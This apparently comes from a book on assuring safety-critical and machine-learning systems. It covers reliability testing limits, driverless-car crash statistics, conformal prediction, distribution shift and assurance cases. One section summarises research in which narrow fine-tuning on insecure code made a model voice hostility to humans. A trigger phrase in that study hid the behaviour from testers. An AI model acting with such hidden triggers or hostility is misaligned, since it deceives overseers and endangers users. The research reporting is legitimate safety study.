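Aviation authorities commonly require that a catastrophic failure condition occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Showing this with 95 percent confidence from testing alone would take three billion hours without such a failure. Running continuously, one copy of the system would need about 342,000 years to log those hours, and a thousand copies would need about 342 years.

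Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* and Littlewood and Strigini's *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, both from 1993, describe this difficulty for software. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the requirement is not excessive, because a system that only just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of failing catastrophically at least once in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems.

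Littlewood and Strigini prefer a Bayesian calculation, but it leads to much the same place. If we start with no opinion about the failure rate and the system then runs for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

After a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it still has about a 1 percent chance of failing in the next ten hours, and only a 50 percent chance of running another 1,000 hours without failing. We would need to have already observed a billion hours without failure to have a 50 percent chance of a billion more.

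Engineers have tried several ways around this. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so progress slows down. In test data from one command and control system, the total running time up to the 130th failure was nearly twelve times the running time up to the 40th, but the estimated mean time to the next failure was less than four times as long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trends of six programs to a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. Finding just the last fault that had to be fixed to reach that target would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out takes more long testing.

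Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the majority decide. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. Some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Three classifiers trained on red-pixel photographs could all learn the pixel rule for a similar reason. Testing for independence leads back to the original problem, because joint failures can be too rare to show up in a century of testing and still be far too frequent for an aircraft.

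A company could also cite its record with earlier products. Even if all six earlier products met their targets and that record applies to the seventh, Laplace's formula gives the seventh only a 7/8 probability of meeting its target.

Engineers can rely on continuity when they test physical structures. A beam that holds 100 tonnes will normally hold 50, so a test under extreme stress also covers milder conditions. Littlewood and Strigini note that engineers usually can't assume this about software, because its failures come from particular combinations of inputs rather than from too much of any one thing.

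Testing is more practical when software makes few decisions and each takes little time to test. Butler and Finelli calculate that, for a system that receives one input a day and fails at the target rate, running ten tests a second would take about 1.3 years on average to produce a failure. Those tests would still generate around 400 million answers, and somebody would have to determine whether each is right.

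### Driverless taxis

In 2016 Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. There were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads in 2013. To show with 95 percent confidence that a driverless car does better, it would have to drive

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. No developer had logged more than about 1.3 million miles at the time, and Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish safety before cars went on sale.

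Waymo's taxis have since covered almost that distance, having driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to the company. This is still not enough for a separate conclusion about deaths, and Waymo says it does not yet have the mileage to compare fatal crashes alone. At the 2013 rate, we would expect about three deaths over that distance, so a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would still have about a 5 percent chance of causing none.

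The company compares more frequent events instead. It takes its own crash counts from the reports it must file with the federal road safety regulator. The human benchmark uses police crash records and estimates of miles driven for passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. The company gives more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most, because crash rates vary widely within a city. It counts every crash, regardless of who was at fault. The table shows crashes in which anyone was injured.

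| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

The overall rate is 82 percent below the benchmark. The rate of crashes with a serious injury or a death is 95 percent below it, with about 3 crashes compared with the 58 expected at the benchmark rate. Three is a small number, but a fleet that averaged nine or more such crashes over the same distance would have three or fewer only about 2 percent of the time. The true reduction is therefore probably at least 85 percent, if the benchmark is right.

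The benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the estimated 32 percent that nobody reports to the police. Without the correction, the benchmark would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74 percent lower. Other differences are harder to correct for. For example, Waymo cannot adjust for the time of day, because it has only annual averages for human mileage.

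The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers, and the company publishes enough data for outsiders to repeat the calculation. Insurance claims provide a partial check from a different kind of record. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo, that found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types for all American driverless operators with that of human drivers, without using mileage. It agrees with Waymo's finding that the cars do particularly well at intersections, but the mix of crash types doesn't show how often crashes happen.

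All this is strong evidence about the streets, weather and software that produced it. Lorenzo Strigini, in a message that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, notes that RAND's calculation assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Waymo's record contains some evidence about the effect of changing cities. The human rate varies more than threefold across the five areas, but the taxis' rate varies by a factor of only 1.7. A sixth city with similar roads and weather would probably give a similar result. This inference does not extend to a city with heavy snow, because none of the five areas gets much.

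The size of Waymo's margin helps here. Suppose a tenth of next year's miles were in snow. The fleet's overall rate would reach the present human benchmark only if the taxis had about 32 injury crashes per million miles in snow, 47 times their current rate. Someone who knows how the cars handle slippery roads might reasonably dismiss that possibility. Ruling it out would support a claim about the fleet's average, but it would not show that the taxis are safe in snow.

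New software raises a similar problem. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that testing supports a reliability claim only for the version tested. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, partly because dividing them would leave too few for each. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new release would need to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show that it is safer. A fleet that drives millions of miles a week can cover that distance fairly quickly, but only while already carrying passengers. Waymo therefore approves each release by other means and later uses the crash record to check its approval process.

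### Reusing evidence after a change

The 3/n bound does not use what people knew before the test, for example that engineers had verified an emergency braking system. Bayesian inference can use such knowledge, but it normally requires a prior probability for every possible failure rate, and when failures are rare the result depends heavily on the prior. *Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only a partial statement of prior belief that the assessor can defend. The assessor then calculates confidence from the least favourable prior consistent with that statement.

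Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply this to RAND's example. Suppose that before any road test an assessor has confidence θ that a car's rate of fatal failures is at most ε, and she wants to show that the rate is at most p, where p is larger than ε. The least favourable prior puts all her confidence exactly at ε and all her doubt just above p, where a clean record counts against it least. After n clean miles, her confidence is

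θe^(−εn) / (θe^(−εn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)).

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let ε be a hundredth of that. If θ is 0.9, the odds that the car is good enough start at 9 to 1, and she needs 19 to 1 for 95 percent confidence. Each clean mile multiplies the odds by e^(p−ε), so she needs

n = ln(19/9) / (p − ε) ≈ 69 million miles.

If θ is only 0.1, the odds start at 1 to 9 and she needs 476 million miles, considerably more than RAND's 275 million.

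The saving in the first case comes entirely from the prior, so before the car has been on the road, somebody has to justify 90 percent confidence that it is a hundred times safer than human drivers. Zhao and colleagues suggest that simple backup systems without learned parts could help justify this confidence, because engineers can verify them by conventional methods. They also show that no amount of incident-free driving can justify a bound below ε, because the assessor has said nothing about lower rates.

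The method can also use evidence gathered before a change in city or software. Suppose the car has driven 69 million clean miles in city A and the company wants to make the same claim for city B. If the assessor is certain that B is no more dangerous than A, she needs no further miles. If she is 99 percent confident, she needs about 19 million clean miles in B. At 80 percent confidence, she needs about 170 million, which is more than A needed from the start, because her strong prior was only about A. The same figures apply to a new software version in the same city.

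A very long clean record in A can even weaken the case for B. It suggests that A is almost free of danger, so B could easily be more dangerous, which makes the assessor's belief that B is no more dangerous than A more doubtful.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which a car moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. The assessor is 80 percent confident for each season that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 traffic scenarios, and 90 percent confident that summer is no worse than winter. She wants to show that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without failure, she is 84.4 percent confident of this. Adding 1,000 winter scenarios without failure raises her confidence to 89.9 percent, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Further winter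 scenarios raise it by less and less.

The 90 percent is again a background premise. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues support it with a count of difficult scenarios, which in their example make up 14 percent of winter driving and 9 percent of summer driving. Such a count includes only difficulties that somebody thought of. If the car's cameras work poorly in low evening sun, and nobody listed that as difficult, the car could do worse in summer despite the count. The calculation makes the assumption visible and limits how much weight old evidence gets, which is better than reusing all of it or throwing it away. However, it cannot test whether the 90 percent is right.

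A company can also build confidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme that starts with a small deployment to limit the possible harm, then uses its clean record to support a larger deployment.

### Conformal prediction

The methods so far put a bound on how often a system fails. *Conformal prediction*, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, instead attaches a margin of error to each prediction and guarantees how often the true value will fall within that margin.

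Suppose the shelter has software that estimates a dog's weight from a photograph, and the staff want a range that contains the true weight 80 percent of the time.

1. The staff weigh nine dogs that played no part in training and note how far off each estimate was. In order of size, the errors are 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0, 2.4 and 5.0 kilograms.
2. With the next dog there will be ten errors, and 80 percent of ten is eight. So they take the eighth smallest of the nine errors, which is 2.4.
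3. The software estimates that the next dog weighs 18.0 kilograms. They report a range of 18.0 ± 2.4, or from 15.6 to 20.4 kilograms.

The guarantee needs one premise, *exchangeability*, which means that every order of the ten dogs was equally likely. If there are no ties, the tenth dog's error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It is among the eight smallest with probability 8/10, and in exactly those cases it is no larger than 2.4.

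This argument applies even to poor software, which makes larger errors and so gets wider ranges, but the 80 percent figure still holds. That figure is an average over all dogs. If a fifth of the dogs are very large, the ranges could be right for 95 percent of the small dogs and only 20 percent of the very large ones.

If the next dog comes from a different process, the guarantee weakens by an amount we can calculate when we know how different the process is. The *total variation distance*, d, between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. Whether the range contains the new dog's true weight depends on the nine old dogs and the new one. Replacing the new dog's distribution changes the probability that it does by at most d, so that probability is still at least 0.8 − d. If 10 percent of new dogs come from an unknown process, d is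 at most 0.1 and the guarantee drops to 70 percent. A direct calculation gives 72 percent, because the range still contains the true weight for 80 percent of the 90 percent of dogs that come from the familiar process.

Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved a more general result in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (2023). Their result allows each old case to come from a slightly different process and lets the user give recent cases more weight. If we know instead that no kind of case will become more than twice as common, the miss rate can at most double, much as in the theorem about new proportions of familiar inputs.

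The distance d must account for the correct answers as well as the inputs, so unlabelled photographs are not enough to determine it. It can also be so large that the guarantee no longer ensures anything, as with red-pixel and yellow-pixel photographs, where d is 1. If a classifier has learned the pixel rule, conformal prediction could give each yellow-pixel photograph a single confident label and be wrong every time.

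### A sepsis model at a new hospital

Epic Systems, an American company, supplies hospitals with patient-record software that includes a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. With a sample that large, chance errors in measuring the model's accuracy on similar patients should be very small.

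In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model at the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis, by 27,697 patients. Their main measure was the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it. Random scoring would give 0.5. The value at Michigan was 0.63, while Epic had reported values between 0.76 and 0.83 to its customers. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alert in 18 percent of all stays but missed 67 percent of those with sepsis.

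The definition of sepsis had changed along with the patients. Epic had defined it partly by billing codes, and the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria, so some of the drop may come from the change in definition. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the drop came from the new site. The drop still matters to a hospital that wants to catch sepsis early, because a good score on the wrong definition doesn't help its patients.

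In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and started recommending that hospitals train it on their own patients before using it. Training on local patients removes one difference between the training data and the patients, but a hospital's patients also change over time. Michigan had already switched off the original model's alerts in April 2020, when Covid-19 patients were triggering too many. Across 24 American hospitals, the share of patients who triggered an alert each day rose from 9 to 21 percent in the first weeks of the pandemic, although the software had not changed.

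## Controlled experiments on shifted data

The Michigan sepsis study could not separate the effect of new patients from that of a new definition of sepsis, because both changed at once. In a controlled experiment, researchers choose what to change and hold the rest fixed. They can also withhold data from training, so they know the right answers for inputs the system has never seen.

### A sine wave beyond its training range

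Aguilar and colleagues tested their theory about indistinguishable processes on the sine function. They trained a neural network to compute sin x for x between −π and π, then tested it between π and 3π. They also trained a network of the same design on the same examples, but gave it sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x. Then they repeated the comparison with TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. TabPFN takes the examples as part of its input, so its weights stayed the same throughout.

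| System | Inputs | Error, −π to π | Error, π to 3π |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | x | 0.3% | 155.9% |
| Neural network | sin x and cos x | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| TabPFN | x | 0.2% | 226.2% |
| TabPFN | sin x and cos x | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Each percentage is the average error divided by the average size of the correct answer. Always answering 0 would score 100 percent, and both systems did worse than that when they had only x.

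The other inputs work because sine and cosine repeat every 2π. The point x = 3π/2 is outside the training range, but its sine is −1 and its cosine is 0, the same as at −π/2, which is inside the range. Every x between π and 3π has the same sine and cosine as x − 2π, which is also inside the range. A system that receives only the sine and cosine therefore gets no new inputs in the test.

A network that receives x gets only new inputs, and its output for them depends on how it is built. The units in this network level off for large inputs, so its output eventually becomes flat while the sine keeps oscillating. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) explain in *Exactness at Inference* that a ReLU network fails differently. It is linear within each of a set of regions, and the outermost regions have no outer edge, so its output continues in a straight line forever. This is correct only if the true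 function is also a straight line there.

The comparison slightly favors the network with sine and cosine inputs, since one of those inputs is the correct answer. But the argument about partners holds for any function that repeats every 2π, and Aguilar and colleagues supplied this repetition as the background premise. The premise would have been false if the data had come from the degree 9 polynomial that nearly matches the sine between −π and π. Beyond the training range, the network with sine and cosine inputs has an error of 99.8 percent when measured against that polynomial.

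A ready-made model can also contain such a premise even if no one has stated it. Aguilar and colleagues gave TimesFM, a forecasting model, values from the polynomial, and it continued them as a sine wave. Its error was 9.5 percent against the sine and 99.8 percent against the polynomial that produced the values.

A network's random starting weights can affect how it extrapolates. Kutz, Battaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with the common task framework*, trained a network 1,000 times from different starting weights on noisy points from a curve of the form A cos Bx + Cx + D, with x between 20 and 40. All the runs fitted these points about equally well, but each run's typical error for x between 0 and 50 was anywhere from about 29 to 185. They warn that a developer could retrain until one run did well by chance and report only that run.

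These results refute the claim that good performance on the training range guarantees good extrapolation. The refutation is deductive, because one counterexample is enough to disprove the claim. The no-free-lunch theorems had already shown that every method that relies only on data fails in some situation. The experiments show that standard networks fail on a function as ordinary as the sine.

### Four tests on scientific data

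Aguilar and colleagues then tried the same comparison in four sciences, with inputs chosen using existing knowledge of each subject. The results for chemistry and planets are error values, as before. The other two are scores on the ranking measure used in the Michigan study, where 1 is perfect.

| Task | What is new in the test | Plain inputs | Inputs based on theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaction rates | Concentrations outside the training range | 24.4% error | 0.0% error |
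| Planets' orbital periods | Wider orbits | 79.0% error | 3.8% error |
| Finding coding DNA | Five other organisms | 0.445 to 0.824 | 0.750 to 0.960 |
| Finding tumours | Another hospital | 0.754 | 0.984 |

The chemical test used simulated data in which one concentration changes at the rate F − Bx₁ − Rx₁x₂, where F, B and R are constants. This rate is linear in x₁ and the product x₁x₂, and ordinary linear regression on those two inputs recovers it exactly.

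For the planets, Aguilar and colleagues trained on 1,881 real planets that orbit closer to their stars than half the distance from the Earth to the sun, and tested on 481 that orbit farther out. Kepler's third law implies that

log T = 1.5 log a − 0.5 log M + constant,

where T is the orbital period, a the size of the orbit and M the mass of the star. Linear regression on log a and log M estimated the two coefficients as 1.493 and −0.493.

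Neural networks given the same inputs still had errors of 16.9 percent on the reaction and 60.9 percent on the planets, so the right inputs were not enough in either case. Sine and cosine bring x back into the training range, but taking logarithms leaves a wide orbit outside it, so the model must still extrapolate. Linear regression extrapolates in a straight line, which happens to be correct here.

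The DNA test gives less clear evidence about extrapolation, because the theory-based inputs also helped on the species used for training. The system learned from yeast DNA to recognise stretches that code for proteins. Its theory-based inputs included the repeating three-letter pattern of the genetic code and the rarity of stop signals within a coding stretch. These inputs raised its score on the tuberculosis bacterium from below 0.5, which is worse than chance, to 0.750, but they also raised its score on yeast from below 0.78 to 0.962.

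The tumour test used tissue slides from Koh and colleagues' *WILDS*, collected from several hospitals that stain their slides differently. A network trained on three hospitals scored about 0.998 on familiar slides and 0.754 on slides from another hospital. Adjusting every image to the same standard stain, using a physical model of how dyes absorb light, raised the score on the other hospital's slides to 0.984. A random colour change with the same mathematical form lowered it to 0.631.

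However, standardising the colour channels of each image gave 0.987. This is hard to reconcile with the thesis of Rocha and colleagues that a model generalises outside its training distribution *only* when its representation has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Standardising the colours gives the network no information about how dyes work. It removes a difference between hospitals that has little to do with tumours, much like painting over the top-left pixel.

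### Nearly correct inputs

Aguilar and colleagues also studied artificial periodic functions of several variables, for which they knew the correct inputs. Good extrapolation required the correct inputs, a model able to represent how the variables interact, and enough examples to cover their combinations. The number of examples needed grew roughly as 4^d for d variables, which is 256 for four variables and 65,536 for eight.

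They then made the inputs slightly wrong by changing the frequency of the sines and cosines by 10 percent. The error within the training range fell from 0.008 to 0.004, while the error beyond it rose from 0.008 to 0.258. A developer who chose between the two versions by their error within the training range would have picked the one that did worse beyond it. In another test, supplying the correct inputs for only some of four variables gave larger errors beyond the range than supplying none.

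Testing candidates on data from just outside the training range works better than cross-validation for choosing between them. In 300 trials with the sine function, Aguilar and colleagues had to pick the correct set of inputs from four candidates. Testing just outside the range identified the correct set every time, while cross-validation did so in 81.3 percent of trials. However, the four candidates always included the correct set, which may not be true in a real problem.

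### Weather models that never saw a strong cyclone

Forecasters want warning of storms stronger than any on record. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) simulated this situation with FourCastNet, an AI weather model trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2015. They removed every training sample with a sea-level pressure below 988 hectopascals in the tropics, a quarter of the data. This removed nearly all tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three of the five categories.

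Training on less data could by itself have made the forecasts worse, so Sun and colleagues made another training set by removing the same amount of data at random while keeping the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose pressure fell below 970 hectopascals.

The networks trained with strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak, and removing a random quarter of the training data made little difference. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When a forecast started from an already strong storm, these networks predicted that it would weaken, and nothing in the forecast indicated the error. Yet they scored about as well as the others on global weather and on weaker cyclones, so the usual tests would not have revealed the problem.

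Sun and colleagues also removed strong cyclones in just one ocean basin, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic, from the training data. These networks did forecast that storms in that basin would intensify, and often produced pressures well below 970 hPa. For 3 of 13 western Pacific storms, they did about as well as networks trained on the full data. The networks had evidently learned something from strong cyclones in one basin that applied to cyclones in another.

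Every training set still included storms from outside the tropics, which can have equally low pressures. They did not help, probably because they work differently. Tropical cyclones draw their energy from the heat released by condensing water, whereas the other storms draw theirs from temperature contrasts in the atmosphere, and their wind and pressure are less closely related. The training data therefore included pressures of 970 hectopascals, but not in tropical cyclones.

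This is strong evidence about FourCastNet and tropical cyclones, because the comparison with random removal rules out the most obvious alternative explanation. Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same weakness, since they learn in much the same way, but they did not test any others. They leave open whether the result holds for other kinds of extreme weather.

Newer models have done better in some respects. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) used 178 cyclones to test three models that produce many possible forecasts instead of one. One, FGN, predicted storm positions better than the leading physics-based system for about 90 percent of the 41 storms they compared in 2025, but it still underestimated the storms' strongest winds.

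Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, found that AI models forecast heat better than the same physics-based system in every region, even for record-breaking events. They attribute many earlier reports of AI weaknesses to unsuitable comparisons between single forecasts. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes conflicting results in that earlier work, with one study finding AI models worse at record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and another finding them marginally better on the most extreme 5 percent of heat and wind events.

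All of this is consistent with the experiment with missing cyclones, because the most extreme 5 percent of events can have many precedents in the training data, and a temperature that breaks the record in one town may be ordinary in another. The best way to test whether a network can extrapolate from weak events to strong ones of the same kind is to remove the strong ones from the training data.

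### Supposedly new materials

Researchers in other fields have removed data in this way and been surprised by how little it mattered. *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials* (Li, Rubungo and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 700 tests, each of a model on a group of materials left out of its training data. The groups included all compounds of one element and all crystals with one kind of symmetry. The main task was to predict formation energy, the energy change when a material forms from its elements.

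For each element in a large database, one study trained models without any compounds of that element, then tested them on those compounds. Its best neural network scored above 0.95 in 85 percent of these tests, on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0. A much simpler method based on decision trees did so in 68 percent. The main failures were on hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen.

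To find out why most of the tests were so easy, Li and colleagues plotted the models' internal representations of the materials on a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training data covered the area around each test point. In one database, 76 percent of magnesium compounds fell in well-covered areas even when all magnesium compounds were left out of the training data. When oxygen compounds were left out, 87 percent of them fell outside well-covered areas, and the network's score on those was close to 0.

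Earlier researchers had trained models on simpler materials, tested them on materials with five or more elements, and presented success on this test as an ability that emerged in large models. Li and colleagues found that 92 percent of the test materials lay within areas that the training data covered well, so they described the test as measuring interpolation.

More training data improved predictions for materials within the range the data covered, but not reliably for materials outside it. When Li and colleagues used the largest database to expand a training set of hydrogen-free materials from 10,000 to 1 million, the average error on hydrogen compounds rose about fivefold, while the error on materials like those in the training set kept falling.

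The map could warn a user before any labels arrive, since it needs only the new inputs. But it shows closeness in the model's own representation, which can mislead. A classifier that has learned to ignore the top-left pixel would place yellow-pixel photographs among the red-pixel ones, and if the pixel rule were correct, the classifier would still mislabel all of them. Li and colleagues knew the true energies, so they could check that errors tended to be smaller in well-covered areas, though the match was imperfect. For a new kind of material, using the map this way assumes that the same tendency holds.

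### Accurate orbits and a false law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the task instead of the range of the inputs. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws. Its predictions were accurate, even for solar systems it had not seen.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the model further on a small set of examples to predict the gravitational force on a planet. Its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas found that the predictions followed a law that did not resemble Newton's and that differed between parts of the data. They conclude that the model had learned a collection of rules of thumb that work for orbits.

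Their general method is to train a model on many small, invented datasets in which the answer depends only on the true state of the system, and then see how it extrapolates. In the board game Othello, the state is the position on the board. Two series of moves that lead to the same position should get the same answer in every invented task, and series that lead to different positions should usually get different answers. Models trained on Othello games tended to extrapolate based on which moves were legal next, even though different positions can allow the same moves.

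Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced much of the failure with orbits to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval a random code, so at the start of training the codes for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for distant ones. After training on 20 billion of these codes, the model still had only a rough map of space, so it could not accurately calculate the distances on which gravitational force depends.

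Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers for the coordinates and added noise to the training sequences so that small errors would not build up. Their transformers then learned orbits well, but their method depended on how many past positions they could use. With a long history, a transformer fitted an ellipse and continued it, much as Kepler did. With only the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of the force, as in Newton's theory.

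So the failure was not inherent in transformers. But Liu and colleagues already knew that a planet's next position depends on its current position and velocity, not its earlier history. They built this knowledge into the model by limiting the history it used, so the knowledge served as a background premise.

### Narrow training and unrelated questions

Additional training on one subject can change a language model's behaviour on subjects absent from the added data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o additional training on 6,000 programming examples whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, about 20 percent of the retrained model's answers were harmful or hostile to people, such as saying that AI should rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers to these questions.

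In a control experiment, the code was equally insecure, but the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The effect almost disappeared. The model's behavior elsewhere therefore depended on the apparent purpose of the code as well as on the code itself.

Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It gave hostile answers mostly when the phrase was present, so someone testing it without knowing the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong. The version of the paper published in *Nature* in 2026 reports hostile answers in up to 50 percent of cases for some models. Because the researchers selected the questions, neither percentage is a rate for questions in general. The experiments do refute the assumption that narrow training has only narrow effects.

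### Familiar accuracy as a guide to new conditions

Many researchers have hoped to predict a model's performance on shifted data from its performance on familiar data. The best-known evidence is from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which compared hundreds of models on familiar data and on shifted test sets, including new photographs of everyday objects, satellite images from other years and wildlife pictures from other cameras. In many cases, the models that were more accurate on familiar data were also more accurate on shifted data, and the results lay close to a straight line after rescaling. The paper also reported weaker relationships, including one for the hospital tissue slides.

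Later experiments have made the exceptions clearer. When Aguilar and colleagues trained the same network on those slides five times, every run was almost perfect on familiar hospitals, but scores on the new hospital varied widely. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of their models carried over well to new crystal structures and less well to new chemical elements. The method with nearly the largest errors on familiar materials was the best or second best when the new element was hydrogen, fluorine or oxygen. A language model given descriptions of crystals did well on familiar materials but was the worst in most of the tests where an element was missing from the training data. Li and colleagues suggest that it treated each element's name as a separate word, with no information about which elements were alike.

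Even a perfect straight line would justify predictions only for the kind of new data on which it was measured. Suppose that three classifiers score 90, 92 and 94 percent on familiar photographs and 70, 73 and 76 percent on photographs from a new camera. If a fourth scores 96 percent on familiar photographs, we might expect it to score 79 percent with the new camera. We can calculate this only because somebody has already labelled photographs from that camera and tested the other classifiers on them. With a different camera, the line could be much steeper or lower, or the points might not form a line at all. For instance, a classifier that follows the animal rule and one that follows the pixel rule would have the same score on familiar photographs but opposite scores on yellow-pixel photographs.

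Tests on many shifts can support a claim about an untested one if all of them are independent draws from the same population of shifts. Under that assumption, if a system has passed tests on 20 different shifts, the calculation for clean trials gives 95 percent confidence that it would fail on fewer than about 14 percent of shifts in the population. But researchers choose shifts they can think of and have labelled data for, rather than drawing them at random, and these may be easier than the ones that come up later. Li and colleagues had more than 700 tests, most of which turned out to be easy. Another 700 easy tests would have lowered the calculated failure rate without making the models any better at predicting the energies of hydrogen compounds.

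## Assurance cases that combine the evidence

A safety claim usually depends on several kinds of evidence, such as test results, a proof about part of the software and a record of use. An assurance case sets out how they support the claim together. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) traces the practice to a British committee on health and safety at work. In the 1970s the committee found that lists of prescribed precautions encouraged people to comply without thinking and were often out of date soon after they took effect. Britain then began to require operators to assess their own risks and explain why their precautions were adequate. Oil and gas companies, railways, armed forces and carmakers now use safety cases.

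### A case for a traffic-sign classifier

An assurance case consists of claims, evidence and argument steps. Evidence records something that people observed, measured or analysed. An argument step gives the reason why some claims or evidence support a further claim. Engineers usually draw the case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. In the Goal Structuring Notation, a standard notation for these trees, claims are *goals*, argument steps are *strategies* and evidence items are *solutions* (*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, 2026).

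Suppose a carmaker wants to claim that its classifier misreads at most one traffic sign in 1,000. Its engineers picked 3,000 signs at random along a set of test roads, and the classifier read them all correctly. They could build the case in two ways.

| | Inductive version | Deductive version |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | In use, the classifier misreads at most one sign in 1,000 | The same |
| Argument step | Error rates in use are usually close to those in tests | If conditions match, the error rate in use equals the rate in tests |
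| Supporting claims | On the test roads, it misreads at most one sign in 1,000 | The same, plus the premise that signs and conditions in use come from the same process as those in the tests |
| Evidence | 3,000 signs read without error | The same, plus evidence about the roads where people will use it |

In the inductive version, the supporting claim could be true and the top claim false, for example if the engineers tested only in summer and the classifier fails in snow. The matching premise in the deductive version rules this out. Rewriting an induction as a deduction doesn't change the risk, but it gives the carmaker a definite statement to investigate. If all the test roads were in Spain, for example, that statement is plainly false for Norway.

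Suppose an assessor is 95 percent confident in the claim about the test roads and 90 percent confident that conditions match. (The bound for clean trials does not by itself entitle her to the first figure, because she also needs a prior probability.) The top claim can be false only if at least one of the two premises is false. However the premises are related, the probability of that is at most 5 + 10 = 15 percent. Her confidence in the top claim should therefore be at least

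0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85.

If the premises are independent, the minimum rises only to 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. Her confidence could reasonably be higher than either figure, because the classifier might also do well on roads unlike the test roads. But small doubts add up quickly. With ten premises at 95 percent each, the minimum is 50 percent, or about 60 percent if they are independent.

Even the simple claim about the test roads needs more support than the table shows. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) discuss a similar case, which starts from the claim that a system "passed N tests". They point out that almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way don't count. The claim has to be that the system passed N tests in succession and that nobody observed any other failures. A reviewer may then ask whether the engineers judged the system's answers correctly,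 followed a sound procedure, and tested the same software that will go into the cars, and the response to each question becomes another claim with its own evidence.

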